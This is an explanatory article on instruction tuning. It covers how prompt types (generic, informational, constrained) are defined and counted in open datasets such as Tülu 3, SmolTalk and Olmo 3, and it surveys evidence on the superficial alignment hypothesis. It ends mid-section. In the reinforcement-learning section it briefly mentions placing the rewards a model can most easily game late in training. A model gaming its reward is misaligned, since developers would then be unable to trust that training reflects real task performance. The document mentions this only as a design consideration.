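# Generic prompts in instruction-tuning data and the abilities that language models learn to use

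## How instruction tuning works and what a generic prompt is

Instruction tuning is the training step that turns a language model from a program that continues text into one that answers requests. Developers collect many requests, pair each with a good response, and adjust the model until it produces similar responses. Some of the requests they choose are broad ("tell me about volcanoes"), some set conditions ("summarise this in three sentences for a ten-year-old"), and some have one right answer, as a mathematics problem does. Researchers disagree about whether the balance between these kinds affects which of its abilities the finished model uses, partly because a few terms are used loosely.

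### From pretraining to instruction tuning

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to give a high probability to the token that comes next at each position. The resulting base model contains a great deal of information but doesn't reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that is asked "What is the capital of France?" and may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", as if the text were a quiz. The book also compares how two models complete the sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gives George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and fragments of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, gives Bush's name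 and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

Post-training covers all the training after pretraining, and instruction tuning normally opens it. Developers put each request and response into a fixed format, with markers that show where the user's text ends and the assistant's begins. The model then practises next-token prediction again, on this new material. If the prompt is $x$ and the response consists of the tokens $y_1$ to $y_n$, the loss, the quantity that training tries to lower, is

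$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, with the prompt and the earlier part of the response before it. A token to which the model gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss. A token at 0.01 adds about 4.6. Lowering the sum makes the example response more probable after that prompt.

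The sum includes only the loss on response tokens. The prompt tokens serve as context, but the model isn't trained to predict them. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison of open instruction datasets, multiplies the loss on prompt tokens by zero, which practitioners call masking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reasons for masking, which are that the model should learn to write answers rather than predict users' questions, and that training on prompts can lead it to memorise them.

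Instead of masking the prompt, *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) includes its tokens in the loss. Shi (2025), in *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, found that this helps most when prompts are long and responses are short. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) gives prompt and response tokens separate weights, which are 0 and 1 in the ordinary masked loss. Masking remains the norm, and under it a type of prompt affects the model through the responses that come with it. A thousand requests for information train a model to write informative passages, and if those passages contain no inference, the model gets no practice at inference from them.

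Long responses also contribute more tokens than short ones. For *Rufus-Air*, an open post-training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tuned a model on 9.01 million examples. After masking, 60.8% of the tokens counted toward the loss. Mathematics and coding-agent examples made up only 18.8% of the examples but 49.1% of those tokens.

### Preference training and reinforcement learning

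Instruction tuning trains a model to imitate, but gives it no signal about which of two acceptable answers is better. Preference training supplies that signal. A judge, either a person or another model, chooses between two responses to the same prompt. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which assigns a single score $r$ to a prompt and response. In the standard version, as Lambert explains, the probability that the judge prefers response A to response B is $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Developers fit the reward model by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the recorded choices.

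Reinforcement learning then uses the scores to train the language model. The model writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs.

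Some requests need no reward model because a program can check the answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model makes several attempts at a problem, and the program compares each final answer with the known one or runs the code against tests. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. Models trained this way typically write a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text, before they answer. The method requires such a check, and no simple program can tell a good answer to "tell me about volcanoes" from a mediocre one.

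Training recipes have grown quickly. By Lambert's account, OpenAI's InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 instruction examples in 2022, followed by a reward model and then RLHF. Two years later, Tülu 3 used about a million examples and a million preference pairs, then finished with RLVR on some 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1 relied mainly on RLVR and added a second round of supervised tuning after it. Several recent recipes first train separate specialist models, then distil them by training one final model to match them all.

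Chang and colleagues train in eight stages: instruction tuning, then reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding and instruction following, then three stages of agent work (using tools over many steps), and finally RLHF for open-ended quality. They put the rewards that a model can most easily game toward the end, to limit the damage. Other teams leave out preference training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a usual path for reasoning and agent work that goes directly from an instruction-tuned model to training with verifiable rewards. On that path, the later training doesn't include requests without a checkable answer.

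Pretraining and post-training have also become less distinct. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces into "midtraining", a phase of 100 billion tokens that follows the main pretraining run of up to 5.9 trillion. Such a base model has been trained on requests and worked answers before any instruction tuning, which complicates any claim about what pretraining alone provides.

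### Three requests about a fallen footbridge

"Tell me about footbridge collapses" is an informational prompt. To answer it well, a model has to recall the common causes (such as corrosion, overloading, wind and neglected maintenance), select the ones worth mentioning and explain them clearly, but it has to work out very little.

A constrained task on the same subject might be: "A deck weighing 240 kilonewtons hangs from eight identical rods that share the load equally. Each rod can carry 50 kilonewtons. How many rods can break before the others give way?" With five rods left, each carries 48 kilonewtons, and the deck holds. With four left, each would have to carry 60, so only three can break. Answering requires modelling and arithmetic, and a program can check the number.

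A user might ask a model to find a hidden cause: "Our footbridge fell at four in the morning, empty, on a night without wind. It had carried a festival crowd that afternoon. Two of the broken rods have rust right across the fracture, and the others show clean metal. What happened?" To answer well, the model has to generate several possible causes and check each against the details. Nobody was on the bridge and the air was still, so neither a crowd nor the wind brought it down at that moment. Rust takes time to form, so the two rusted rods had probably broken well before that night, and the clean ones failed later under the extra load. The crowd may have brought one of them close to breaking. A careful answer would add that a boat could have struck the bridge and suggest looking for marks.

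One poor response to that last request lists the common causes of footbridge collapses and recommends an inspection. This answers the informational prompt instead, but the mistake is easy to overlook because every sentence in the response is true.

People could reasonably call both "Tell me about footbridge collapses" and "What happened?" generic. The word can mean that the subject is broad, that the request states no conditions, or that there is no way to check the answer. A prompt can easily have one of these properties without the others.

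| Request | Broad subject | Stated conditions | Checkable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell me about bridges | Yes | No | No |
| Tell me about rust in suspension rods | No | No | No |
| Write a history of bridges in exactly 200 words | Yes | Yes | Only the length |
| In which year did the Tacoma Narrows Bridge fall? | No | No | Yes |
| How many rods can break before the others give way? | No | Yes | Yes |
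| What happened to our footbridge? | No | No | Seldom |

Breadth is the least useful of the three, since a narrow question can be as undemanding as a wide one. For training purposes, a generic prompt is a request on any subject that states no conditions and has no single checkable answer. An informational prompt is a generic prompt that asks for facts or a textbook-style explanation. A constrained task states conditions or has a checkable answer. The question about the fallen footbridge is generic but not informational, because it gives the model observations to explain and sets no conditions for the answer.

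Published categories do not separate generic prompts from other prompts. In *Datasets for Large Language Models*, a survey of 444 datasets, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024) sort instructions into broad classes, including "Open QA". This class includes both common-knowledge questions with standard answers and open-ended questions without them, so counting Open QA examples does not give the number of generic prompts.

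### Capability, deployment and the directions of reasoning

A model that gives the poor answer about the footbridge may be unable to do better, or it may be able to but not do so when someone simply asks what happened. A model's capability is what it can do under the best prompt or after light further training. A model deploys a capability when it uses it on an ordinary prompt that does not ask for it. To find out whether the model lacked the capability or failed to deploy it, one could tell the same model to list five possible causes and check each against every detail. Researchers call this kind of help elicitation. If the answer is now good, the earlier failure was one of deployment.

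Cognitive scientists have long made a similar distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to base models. A base model that cannot answer a test in the required format may still give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one.

A model's tendencies can also keep it from using an ability it has. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) treats a capability as a hidden property that is always better to have more of, and a propensity as a systematic tendency that a model can have too much or too little of. In one example, a model chooses between a sure $10, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance has the highest average payoff, $15, but a very cautious model takes the $10 and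 a reckless one goes for the $500, even though both might be perfectly able to calculate the averages.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) describes a test of the small model Llama-3.1-8B on short stories about people. The model identified a character's mental state 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted the character's next action only 28.9% of the time. When the prompt included a reminder of the mental state, the accuracy of these predictions rose to 63.2%.

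The abilities in dispute are mostly kinds of reasoning, which differ in the direction of inference. Deductive reasoning runs forward from premises. Under the strict definition in *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (2025), each step must follow from the input and earlier steps, so true premises guarantee a true answer. For example, if five rods can carry 50 kilonewtons each and the load on each is 48, the deck holds.

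Abductive reasoning infers a hidden cause from an observation, such as an old break from a rusted fracture. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *Wiring the 'Why'*, trace it to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who gave it this form: a surprising fact C is observed; if A were true, C would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect A. They divide abductive reasoning into generating hypotheses and selecting the best one, and a model could be good at only one of these.

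Inductive reasoning goes from several cases to a general rule. If the rods on nine fallen bridges all broke at the lower thread, rods of that type probably fail there. Analogical reasoning goes from one case to a similar one. For example, an engineer who knows that a ski lift's cable corroded where water collected will look for where water collects on a footbridge.

*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) points out that deduction is deterministic while induction and abduction are probabilistic. Inductive and abductive answers are usually harder to check outside artificial settings, but Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, built a small artificial world in which a program can check answers to deductive, abductive, inductive and analogical tasks. Its stories follow objects as they pass among people with fixed family ties. The deductive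 task is to work out an object's final state, such as who ends up with a red ball. The abductive task is to recover a missing event or starting fact. In the inductive task the model infers a kinship rule from examples, and in the analogical task it applies the relation between one pair of people to another pair. So a prompt that asks for a hidden cause can be a constrained task, and the direction of reasoning doesn't determine whether the answer can be checked.

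### The question and three views of it

The question is whether the data mix, meaning the types of prompts in the training data and the share of each, affects which capabilities a model uses, and whether some directions of reasoning stay weak as a result.

One view, best known in the form of the superficial alignment hypothesis, is that a model acquires its abilities in pretraining and tuning only brings them out. Another is that a model uses the skills its tuning examples require, so a model tuned mainly on informational prompts will give information when it should reason. The most recent view is that post-training now concentrates on problems with checkable answers and neglects open-ended reasoning.

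## What instruction datasets ask models to do

Requests for information seldom make up most of the open instruction datasets that researchers have sorted and counted. The worry that such requests leave reasoning unpractised matters only if they do. Most recent mixes contain more mathematics and code than requests for information, and mathematics and code make up a far larger share of these mixes than of what people type into chatbots. The figures depend heavily on who defines the categories and on whether one counts examples, distinct prompts or tokens. Outsiders have no figures for the leading commercial models.

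### Where the prompts came from

The first large instruction datasets contained almost no open-ended requests. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, built the FLAN collection from 62 existing academic datasets for tasks such as translation and sentiment classification. For each dataset, they wrote ten templates that turned an item into an instruction. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022) expanded this approach to 1,616 tasks of 76 types, and each task had a written definition and examples. Nearly all of these tasks have a reference answer, because they were originally made to test language software.

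OpenAI took its prompts from customers instead. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had contractors sort the prompts used for the reward model by purpose. Generation, such as writing a story or an email, made up 45.6%, followed by open question answering (12.4%), brainstorming (11.2%), chat (8.4%), rewriting (6.6%) and summarisation (4.2%). Classification, extraction and questions about a supplied text each made up less than 4%. Most of these requests were probably generic, though few were open questions.

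Customers' prompts are private, so other developers looked for substitutes. In *Self-Instruct* (2022), Wang, Kordi and colleagues started from 175 hand-written tasks, showed a few at a time to GPT-3 and had it write more. This produced 52,445 instructions, of which 11,584 (22%) were classification tasks. A Stanford team repeated the procedure in 2023 with a newer OpenAI model and released the 52,000 resulting examples as Alpaca, but did not report category shares. In the same year, the software company Databricks asked its employees to write prompts and answers. The resulting dataset, Dolly, comes closest of the early collections to being informational, with 5,933 of its 15,011 records (40%) labeled "open QA" or "general QA".

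WildChat, released in 2024, was again collected from real users, who agreed to share a million conversations anonymously in return for free access to ChatGPT. For *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to sort such prompts by purpose. In 56% of the WildChat queries, users asked the model to create or transform content, for instance by writing, summarising or translating.

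Recent open mixes combine all these sources. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) analyzes two of the largest. In Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, FLAN and WildChat each supply about 10% of the examples, and a hand-written set called No Robots supplies 1%. Another 31% were made with a method based on Self-Instruct. To get varied problems, the developers had a model write each one from the standpoint of a different invented person.

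SmolTalk, from Hugging Face, relies even more on model-written prompts. Its largest component, 40% of the examples, consists of conversations produced with a method called Magpie. Magpie gives a tuned model a conversation template with a blank user turn, and the model fills in a plausible request.

### How a model sorts prompts, and how it can err

Few teams can afford to have people read a million prompts. Djuhera and colleagues had a language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, assign each conversation one primary label from a list of twelve.

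| Label | Tülu 3 | SmolTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 36% | 23% |
| Information seeking | 25% | 20% |
| Coding and debugging | 15% | 13% |
| Editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice seeking | about 10% | about 30% |
| Reasoning | about 5% | about 3% |

The figures for reasoning combine the separate shares for single-turn and multi-turn conversations. Information seeking is the second most common label in both datasets, but the scarcity of the reasoning label may matter more. The judge's instructions define reasoning as a request that "requires logical thinking". Mathematics and coding have their own labels, so the reasoning label mostly covers other kinds of reasoning.

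These labels can be wrong, partly because the judge must choose one primary label and many prompts deserve more than one. The question about the fallen footbridge asks for a specific fact, requires logical thinking and could pass for a request for advice. The judge's instructions describe information seeking as a request for "specific information or facts", so a judge that goes by the wording alone could easily label the footbridge question as information seeking. The information-seeking share may therefore include some abductive problems, and the reasoning share may be too low.

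The list of twelve labels also has none for safety, although about 12% of Tülu 3 comes from safety collections. These contain harmful requests for the model to refuse and harmless ones that look similar. The prompts end up under other labels, so a dangerous question can count as information seeking.

Djuhera and colleagues put the labelling failure rate below 3%, but this counts only outputs that their software could not read, such as a label with mismatched brackets, and misses labels that were readable but wrong. Ratings of prompt quality also varied with the model used as judge. On samples of 30,000 examples, Qwen2-72B-Instruct rated far more prompts "excellent" than Llama did. There is no obvious reason why labels for prompt type would not vary too.

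Another method is to classify each example by the collection it came from, which is easy and repeatable but produces very different numbers. When Djuhera and colleagues group SmolTalk by source, mathematics falls from 23% to 4.6%, and they describe it as underrepresented. The share falls partly because they file another mathematics collection, 9.9% of the dataset, under "reasoning", and file the Magpie conversations, which also contain mathematics, under "general". In Tülu 3, 13.8% of the examples come under the source heading "reasoning", but all three collections under it are mathematical. Someone who read only that heading would conclude that the dataset has nearly three times as much general reasoning as the judge found.

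In *Support or Magnitude?*, Le (2026) also sorted by source, dividing a pool of about 100,000 Tülu 3 examples into nine categories. Mathematics was again the largest, followed by safety and coding. Le's scheme has no category for information seeking, so the quarter of the dataset that the judge labelled as information seeking is spread over categories such as general chat and multilingual.

Filtering for quality also changes the mix. The judge rated 96% of Tülu 3's mathematics prompts "excellent", but only 34% of its information-seeking prompts, and rated another 19% of the information-seeking prompts "poor" or "very poor". A short question from a real user often lacks context that a generated mathematics problem includes. When Djuhera and colleagues kept only the best-rated examples from samples of the two datasets, the share of information-seeking prompts fell to 12%. They later relaxed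 the filter to restore some of the lost types. A developer who filters for clear prompts can therefore remove generic ones unintentionally.

### Counting the Olmo 3 data

In the tuning data for Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's later model, the relative sizes of the sources depend greatly on whether one counts rows or distinct prompts. A row is one prompt with one response, and some prompts appear in many rows with different responses. Ettinger and colleagues list the sources of all 2,268,468 rows that they used to tune Olmo 3 Think 7B, the smaller version that writes reasoning traces. The largest mathematics source has 752,997 rows and repeats each prompt up to 16 times, so it has at least about 47,000 distinct prompts. Some prompts have fewer than 16 copies because the team discarded incomplete responses. WildChat contributes 83,054 rows, with no such repetition. The mathematics source therefore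 has nine times as many rows as WildChat, but probably only a little over half as many distinct prompts.

Three other sources, one of science and two of code, also repeat prompts. The right-hand columns below are based on the smallest possible number of distinct prompts, which is the number if every prompt in all four sources with repeated prompts appears 16 times.

| Category | Rows | Share of rows | Distinct prompts, at least | Share of distinct prompts |
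|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science | 956,835 | 42% | 158,000 | 17% |
| Code | 669,354 | 30% | 149,000 | 16% |
| Precise instruction following | 358,915 | 16% | 359,000 | 38% |
| Multilingual | 98,597 | 4% | 99,000 | 10% |
| General chat | 89,854 | 4% | 90,000 | 9% |
| Safety | 89,642 | 4% | 90,000 | 9% |
| Other | 5,271 | 0.2% | 5,000 | 0.6% |

Counting only distinct prompts more than doubles the share of general chat, but that share is still below a tenth. Precise instruction following becomes the largest category. Its prompts set conditions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a banned word. Many of these prompts would be generic without the conditions. A request to describe volcanoes in exactly four paragraphs is constrained, but the model mostly practises counting paragraphs and recalling facts about volcanoes.

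The number of rows is a fair measure of how much practice each type gets, because 16 worked solutions to one problem give a model 16 rounds of practice, and each solution may take a different route to the answer. The number of distinct problems is a better measure of coverage, since a set of 47,000 problems can't include more than 47,000 different situations, however many solutions accompany them.

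The mix of prompts changes again after instruction tuning. Ettinger and colleagues used 200,000 prompts for preference training. WildChat supplies 20% of these, compared with under 4% of the instruction-tuning rows, and the collections listed as mathematics supply just under 10%. For reinforcement learning they used 104,869 prompts, of which 29% are mathematics, 29% precise instruction following, 22% code and 20% general chat. A third of the general chat prompts are university-level exam questions with known answers. The instruction-tuning data alone therefore understates how much open conversation the model was trained on.

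### Counting tokens, and the mixes of 2026

Since the training loss is a sum over response tokens, the share of tokens is often closer than the share of rows to what a model practises. The two are related simply. If a category makes up a fraction $w_i$ of the examples and its examples have an average length $L_i$, its share of the tokens is

$$\frac{w_i L_i}{\sum_j w_j L_j}$$

where the sum runs over all categories. *TrajLong* (2026), which describes training for long agent tasks, uses this calculation for its own mix, with $L_i$ taken over the long sequences into which the conversations are packed. Customer-service conversations with tool use make up 37.8% of what the model samples in training and 40.0% of the tokens.

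The gap can be much wider. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two sets of coding-agent examples with the same number of samples and similar sources, one with reasoning traces and one without. The set with traces makes up about 45% of the mix by tokens, and the other about 30%. The Rufus-Air recipe has a similar gap for its mathematics and coding-agent examples.

Counting by examples or by tokens gives similar shares when responses are of similar length. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), on a very small model that Alibaba built for phones, gives both counts for its 3.16 million examples. Knowledge questions are 24% of the examples and 26% of the tokens, and code is 31% of both. The published table for Olmo 3 counts only examples. Mathematical traces tend to be long, and the team allowed up to 32,000 tokens when it regenerated unfinished ones, so mathematics probably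 makes up more than 42% of the tokens.

The share of the MNN-Pocket data counted as question answering also depends heavily on the categories used. A classification by capability puts 26% of the 1.83 billion tokens under "Knowledge QA." A classification of the same tokens by task family puts 8% under "Application Development & General QA," with more questions under science and general Chinese-language tasks.

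Several mixes from 2026 have moved toward agent work. In the Laguna mix, coding-agent examples make up about 75% of the tokens, mathematics about 3%, and everything else, including any ordinary conversation, the remaining 22%. The developers kept only mathematics problems with numeric answers and removed those that were too easy. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, reports more than seven million tuning examples, with a much larger proportion of agent tasks than for its smaller predecessor.

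Generic prompts can still be the largest group, and the best recent evidence is another NVIDIA model, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). Its reported example counts add up to roughly 27 million. About 10.6 million (40%) are general chat, compared with 5.2 million for mathematics and 5.3 million for competitive and scientific coding. Some of the chat prompts come from WildChat and a similar log of real conversations, and these presumably include many requests for information.

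Chat would predominate even more over code in this mix if only distinct prompts were counted. The developers turned about 165,000 distinct competitive-coding prompts into 4.2 million reasoning traces, or about 25 per prompt. The chat data may also contain repeated prompts, but no count of its distinct prompts is available.

Yet this mix gives little support to the worry that models don't practise reasoning, because about 9.5 million of the chat examples include a reasoning trace before the answer. A model tuned on them is trained to write out its reasoning even when the user has only asked for a paragraph about San Francisco. Whether that reasoning includes any real inference depends on the trace. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* prints one for a question about what to prepare for a summer trip there, in which the unpredictable weather is the reason for emphasising layers of clothing. This is a short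 deduction from a recalled fact, much simpler than weighing rival explanations.

Generic prompts are the majority in at least one 2026 mix. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) presents a family of Portuguese models. In the tuning data for the version that answers without reasoning traces, "general instruction following" makes up 80% of the tokens, mathematics and step-by-step reasoning make up 3%, and coding makes up 0.3%. Filtering explains part of the imbalance, because the developers kept all the general examples but only those with a quality score of at least 4.5 in the other categories. A category this broad can also include constrained tasks, so 80% is an upper limit on generic prompts of that type, not an estimate of informational ones.

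Informational prompts do not dominate Tülu 3, SmolTalk, Olmo 3 or Laguna, and it is uncertain whether they dominate the two mixes in which chat or general instructions are the largest category. The premise that they dominate fits some of the data from 2023 better, though even Dolly was only 40% open and general questions.

### What the leading laboratories leave out

These figures come from developers who chose to publish them. Djuhera and colleagues point out that most post-training datasets remain proprietary for reasons of licensing and intellectual property. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish long documents on the abilities and risks of their current models, but no breakdown of tuning prompts comparable to the 2022 InstructGPT table, so people outside these companies can't tell whether informational prompts make up 5% of the mix or 50%.

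Open developers also omit details about their data mixes. The Laguna report doesn't break down its 22% "non-agentic" share, and the Nemotron 3 Super chart omits every dataset that makes up less than 1% of the mix. Djuhera and colleagues complain that even teams that release their data often don't explain which experiments led to their chosen proportions.

The undisclosed data also affects open models indirectly. Many of the chat responses in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* come from GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI released without its training data. A model tuned on these responses learns patterns of response that GPT-OSS-120B learned from an unknown mix of data, so even a complete list of prompts would only partly explain how the tuned model answers.

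### What users ask

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) used automated classifiers to sort a large sample of messages from consumer accounts. By mid-2025, practical guidance made up about 29% of use, seeking information 24% and writing 24%. Requests count as practical guidance when the answer depends on the person, such as a training plan for someone with a bad knee, and as seeking information when it doesn't, such as the rules of a marathon. Only 4.2% of messages concerned computer programming, and about 3% were requests for mathematical calculation.

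These numbers are far smaller than the 42% for mathematics and science and the 30% for code in the Olmo 3 rows. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because another 10% of messages asked for tutoring or teaching, which must include mathematics homework, and the sample leaves out programmers who reach the models through other software. Even so, no plausible correction would make mathematics and code the main things ChatGPT's consumer users ask for.

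By this measure, requests for information make up almost the same share of ChatGPT traffic as the judge found in Tülu 3. Ceron and colleagues found a higher share when they applied their classifiers to more than 1.8 million prompts in four collections of real conversations. Information seeking averaged 40% of users' turns, and it ranged from 42% to 74% in the three collections other than WildChat. The 74% figure comes from a survey in which about a thousand people each donated up to ten prompts.

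Part of the difference from ChatGPT's 24% comes from definitions. Ceron and colleagues count advice and any problem-solving that needs outside knowledge as information seeking, and they have no category for mathematics. They also count single turns, whereas the Tülu 3 and SmolTalk labels apply to whole conversations. Their classifiers score between 0.81 and 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the shares are approximate.

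Their most useful distinction is between factoid and analytical queries for information. A factoid query is one that a single verifiable source could answer, such as a request for the capital of France. An analytical query needs comparison, prediction, judgement or advice, such as a question about the pros and cons of living there. About 60% of the information-seeking queries were analytical, so users seeking information more often asked the model to work something out than to recall a fact. If information seeking is 40% of all turns, analytical queries are about 24% of all turns and factoid queries about 16%.

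The footbridge question would be an analytical query. So would a question in their dataset about how much purchasing power inflation would remove in a given scenario, which is partly a calculation. The category is therefore wider than abductive reasoning or any other single direction of reasoning. It also includes requests for simple how-to instructions, which a model can often recall whole.

Developers who train on real conversations rarely use them unfiltered. Ettinger and colleagues removed or thinned out excessive greetings in WildChat and requests for images, which their model can't produce. They also found that a few enthusiasts had a large effect on the logs. In a draft set of 57,819 chat prompts for reinforcement learning, a fictional character called Natsuki appeared 1,284 times, and the team limited every character to ten appearances.

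They also filtered the WildChat part of the reinforcement-learning data, sampling only English prompts that "do not require reasoning (such as math and code)". Mathematics and code had their own sections of the dataset, so the aim was presumably to avoid duplication. But this filter could easily also discard open-ended reasoning requests like the one about the fallen footbridge.

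## The view that tuning only brings out what pretraining taught

Informational prompts make up a minority of most recent mixes. If tuning only brings out what pretraining taught, raising their share to nearly 100% would hardly matter, because almost any decent set of examples could teach a model to answer like an assistant. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls this view a "dominant perspective". *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the strongest conclusion from it, that no post-training can bring out an ability the model didn't acquire in pretraining.

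The evidence for this view is strong for everyday requests. It is weaker on whether a model will reason without being asked, because most of the experiments measure what a model can do after a small, targeted intervention.

### A thousand examples

The best-known statement of this view is *LIMA*, which appeared when tuning sets were already growing to millions of examples. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, without preference training or reinforcement learning. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment (here, the training that makes it an assistant) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

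Most of the thousand prompts were probably generic. Zhou and colleagues took 400 questions from Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow and 150 story premises from Reddit. They wrote another 200 prompts themselves and added 50 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions. So about 60% of the examples came from Stack Exchange and wikiHow, where people look for facts, explanations or instructions.

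Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of the leading systems of the time. They rated LIMA's answer as good or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size tuned on the 52,000 Alpaca examples. On 20 prompts unlike anything in its tuning data, 45% of its answers were excellent and 20% failed, close to its results on a general sample.

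With a smaller model, Zhou and colleagues increased the number of Stack Exchange examples up to sixteenfold and saw no improvement in the ratings. Variety did help, as 2,000 assorted Stack Exchange questions produced a better model than 2,000 wikiHow prompts, all of which began "How to". Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the two sites also differ in other ways.

Two small additions to the data had large effects. The original thousand examples included no multi-turn conversations, and in live chats the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the team added 30 conversations, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. The model had also struggled to follow a prescribed structure. Adding six examples with such structures enabled it to write a marketing plan under five given headings, though none of the six was a marketing plan.

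Zhou and colleagues count the conversation experiment as support for their hypothesis, since 30 examples could hardly teach a model to converse from scratch. That seems right, but the model had often failed to use this ability until its tuning data included examples of it. The experiment is therefore also evidence that what the tuning data covers affects which abilities a model uses.

### Tuning without instructions

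LIMA's data paired each request with a suitable answer. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) deleted the requests and tuned models on the responses alone. Hewitt recalls in a blog post about the paper that he expected a "nonsense model" and ran the test only to make sure that it failed.

Tuning on responses alone worked fairly well. A language model judged the answers against those of the same base model tuned on the full pairs, so equal quality would give a win rate of 50%. Llama-2-7B tuned on responses alone won 43.3% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the untuned model. For OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately included instruction data in its pretraining, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%.

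Hewitt and colleagues found a likely reason in the base models. They tested whether a model, given a request, assigned a higher probability to the right response than to the response for a different request. The untuned Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than the tuned version (77.4%). So a base model can already match answers to requests, but it seldom writes the answer because it gives an even higher probability to other text, such as a further question. Training on responses makes answers in general more likely, and the model can then use the matching it learned in pretraining.

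The team next kept the requests but limited them to a single task. One dataset had 571 poems with their titles, and another had 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math word problems.

| Tuning data | Win rate, Llama-2-7B | Win rate, OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
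| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The comparison is again with the same base model tuned on all of LIMA. The poetry-tuned model answered a question about how the US states got their names with a paragraph of prose about geography and early settlers. Only the chess data didn't produce this effect, and models tuned on it answered almost everything with a chess game.

Hewitt and colleagues even got Llama-2-7B to follow instructions without further training, by adjusting its word probabilities with three hand-written rules. The rules made stopping more likely as the answer grew, penalised repeated words, and changed the probabilities of 15 particular words throughout. The adjusted model won 24.4% of comparisons.

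In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) also tuned models on responses alone, using four base models and three datasets. Human raters judged 91% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers excellent when it was tuned only on Alpaca's responses, 97% when it was tuned on the requests as well, and 5% when it was not tuned. Tuning on 1,000 news passages that GPT-4o had tidied up also produced a model that could answer varied requests.

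Leaving requests out of the training data mattered more when a prompt set several conditions. On a test that counts how many of a prompt's requirements an answer meets, the Alpaca version scored 0.69 when trained without requests and 0.77 when trained with them. One prompt asked for keywords after each exam question, separated by semicolons. The model tuned on responses alone put the keywords before the questions and separated them with commas.

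These results are hard to reconcile with any theory in which a model can do only what its tuning prompts ask for. They are weaker evidence about reasoning, because a win rate of 23% is still far below 50%, and a model can answer many everyday requests by recalling facts and presenting them clearly.

The mathematics-tuned model used the full style of its training solutions only on prompts that resembled mathematics problems. On other prompts it wrote ordinary answers, though it often ended them with four hash marks and a number, as the solutions do. A model that usually answers open questions with encyclopedia-style passages might therefore keep doing so after training on mathematics.

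### Task complexity

Terms such as "capabilities" and "format" are vague enough for both sides to claim the same results as support. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity measured in bits. A task $T$ consists of possible inputs and outputs, a probability for each input, and a rule for scoring answers. For GSM8K, the inputs are word problems, and the rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program's score on the task is the average score of its answers over the inputs.

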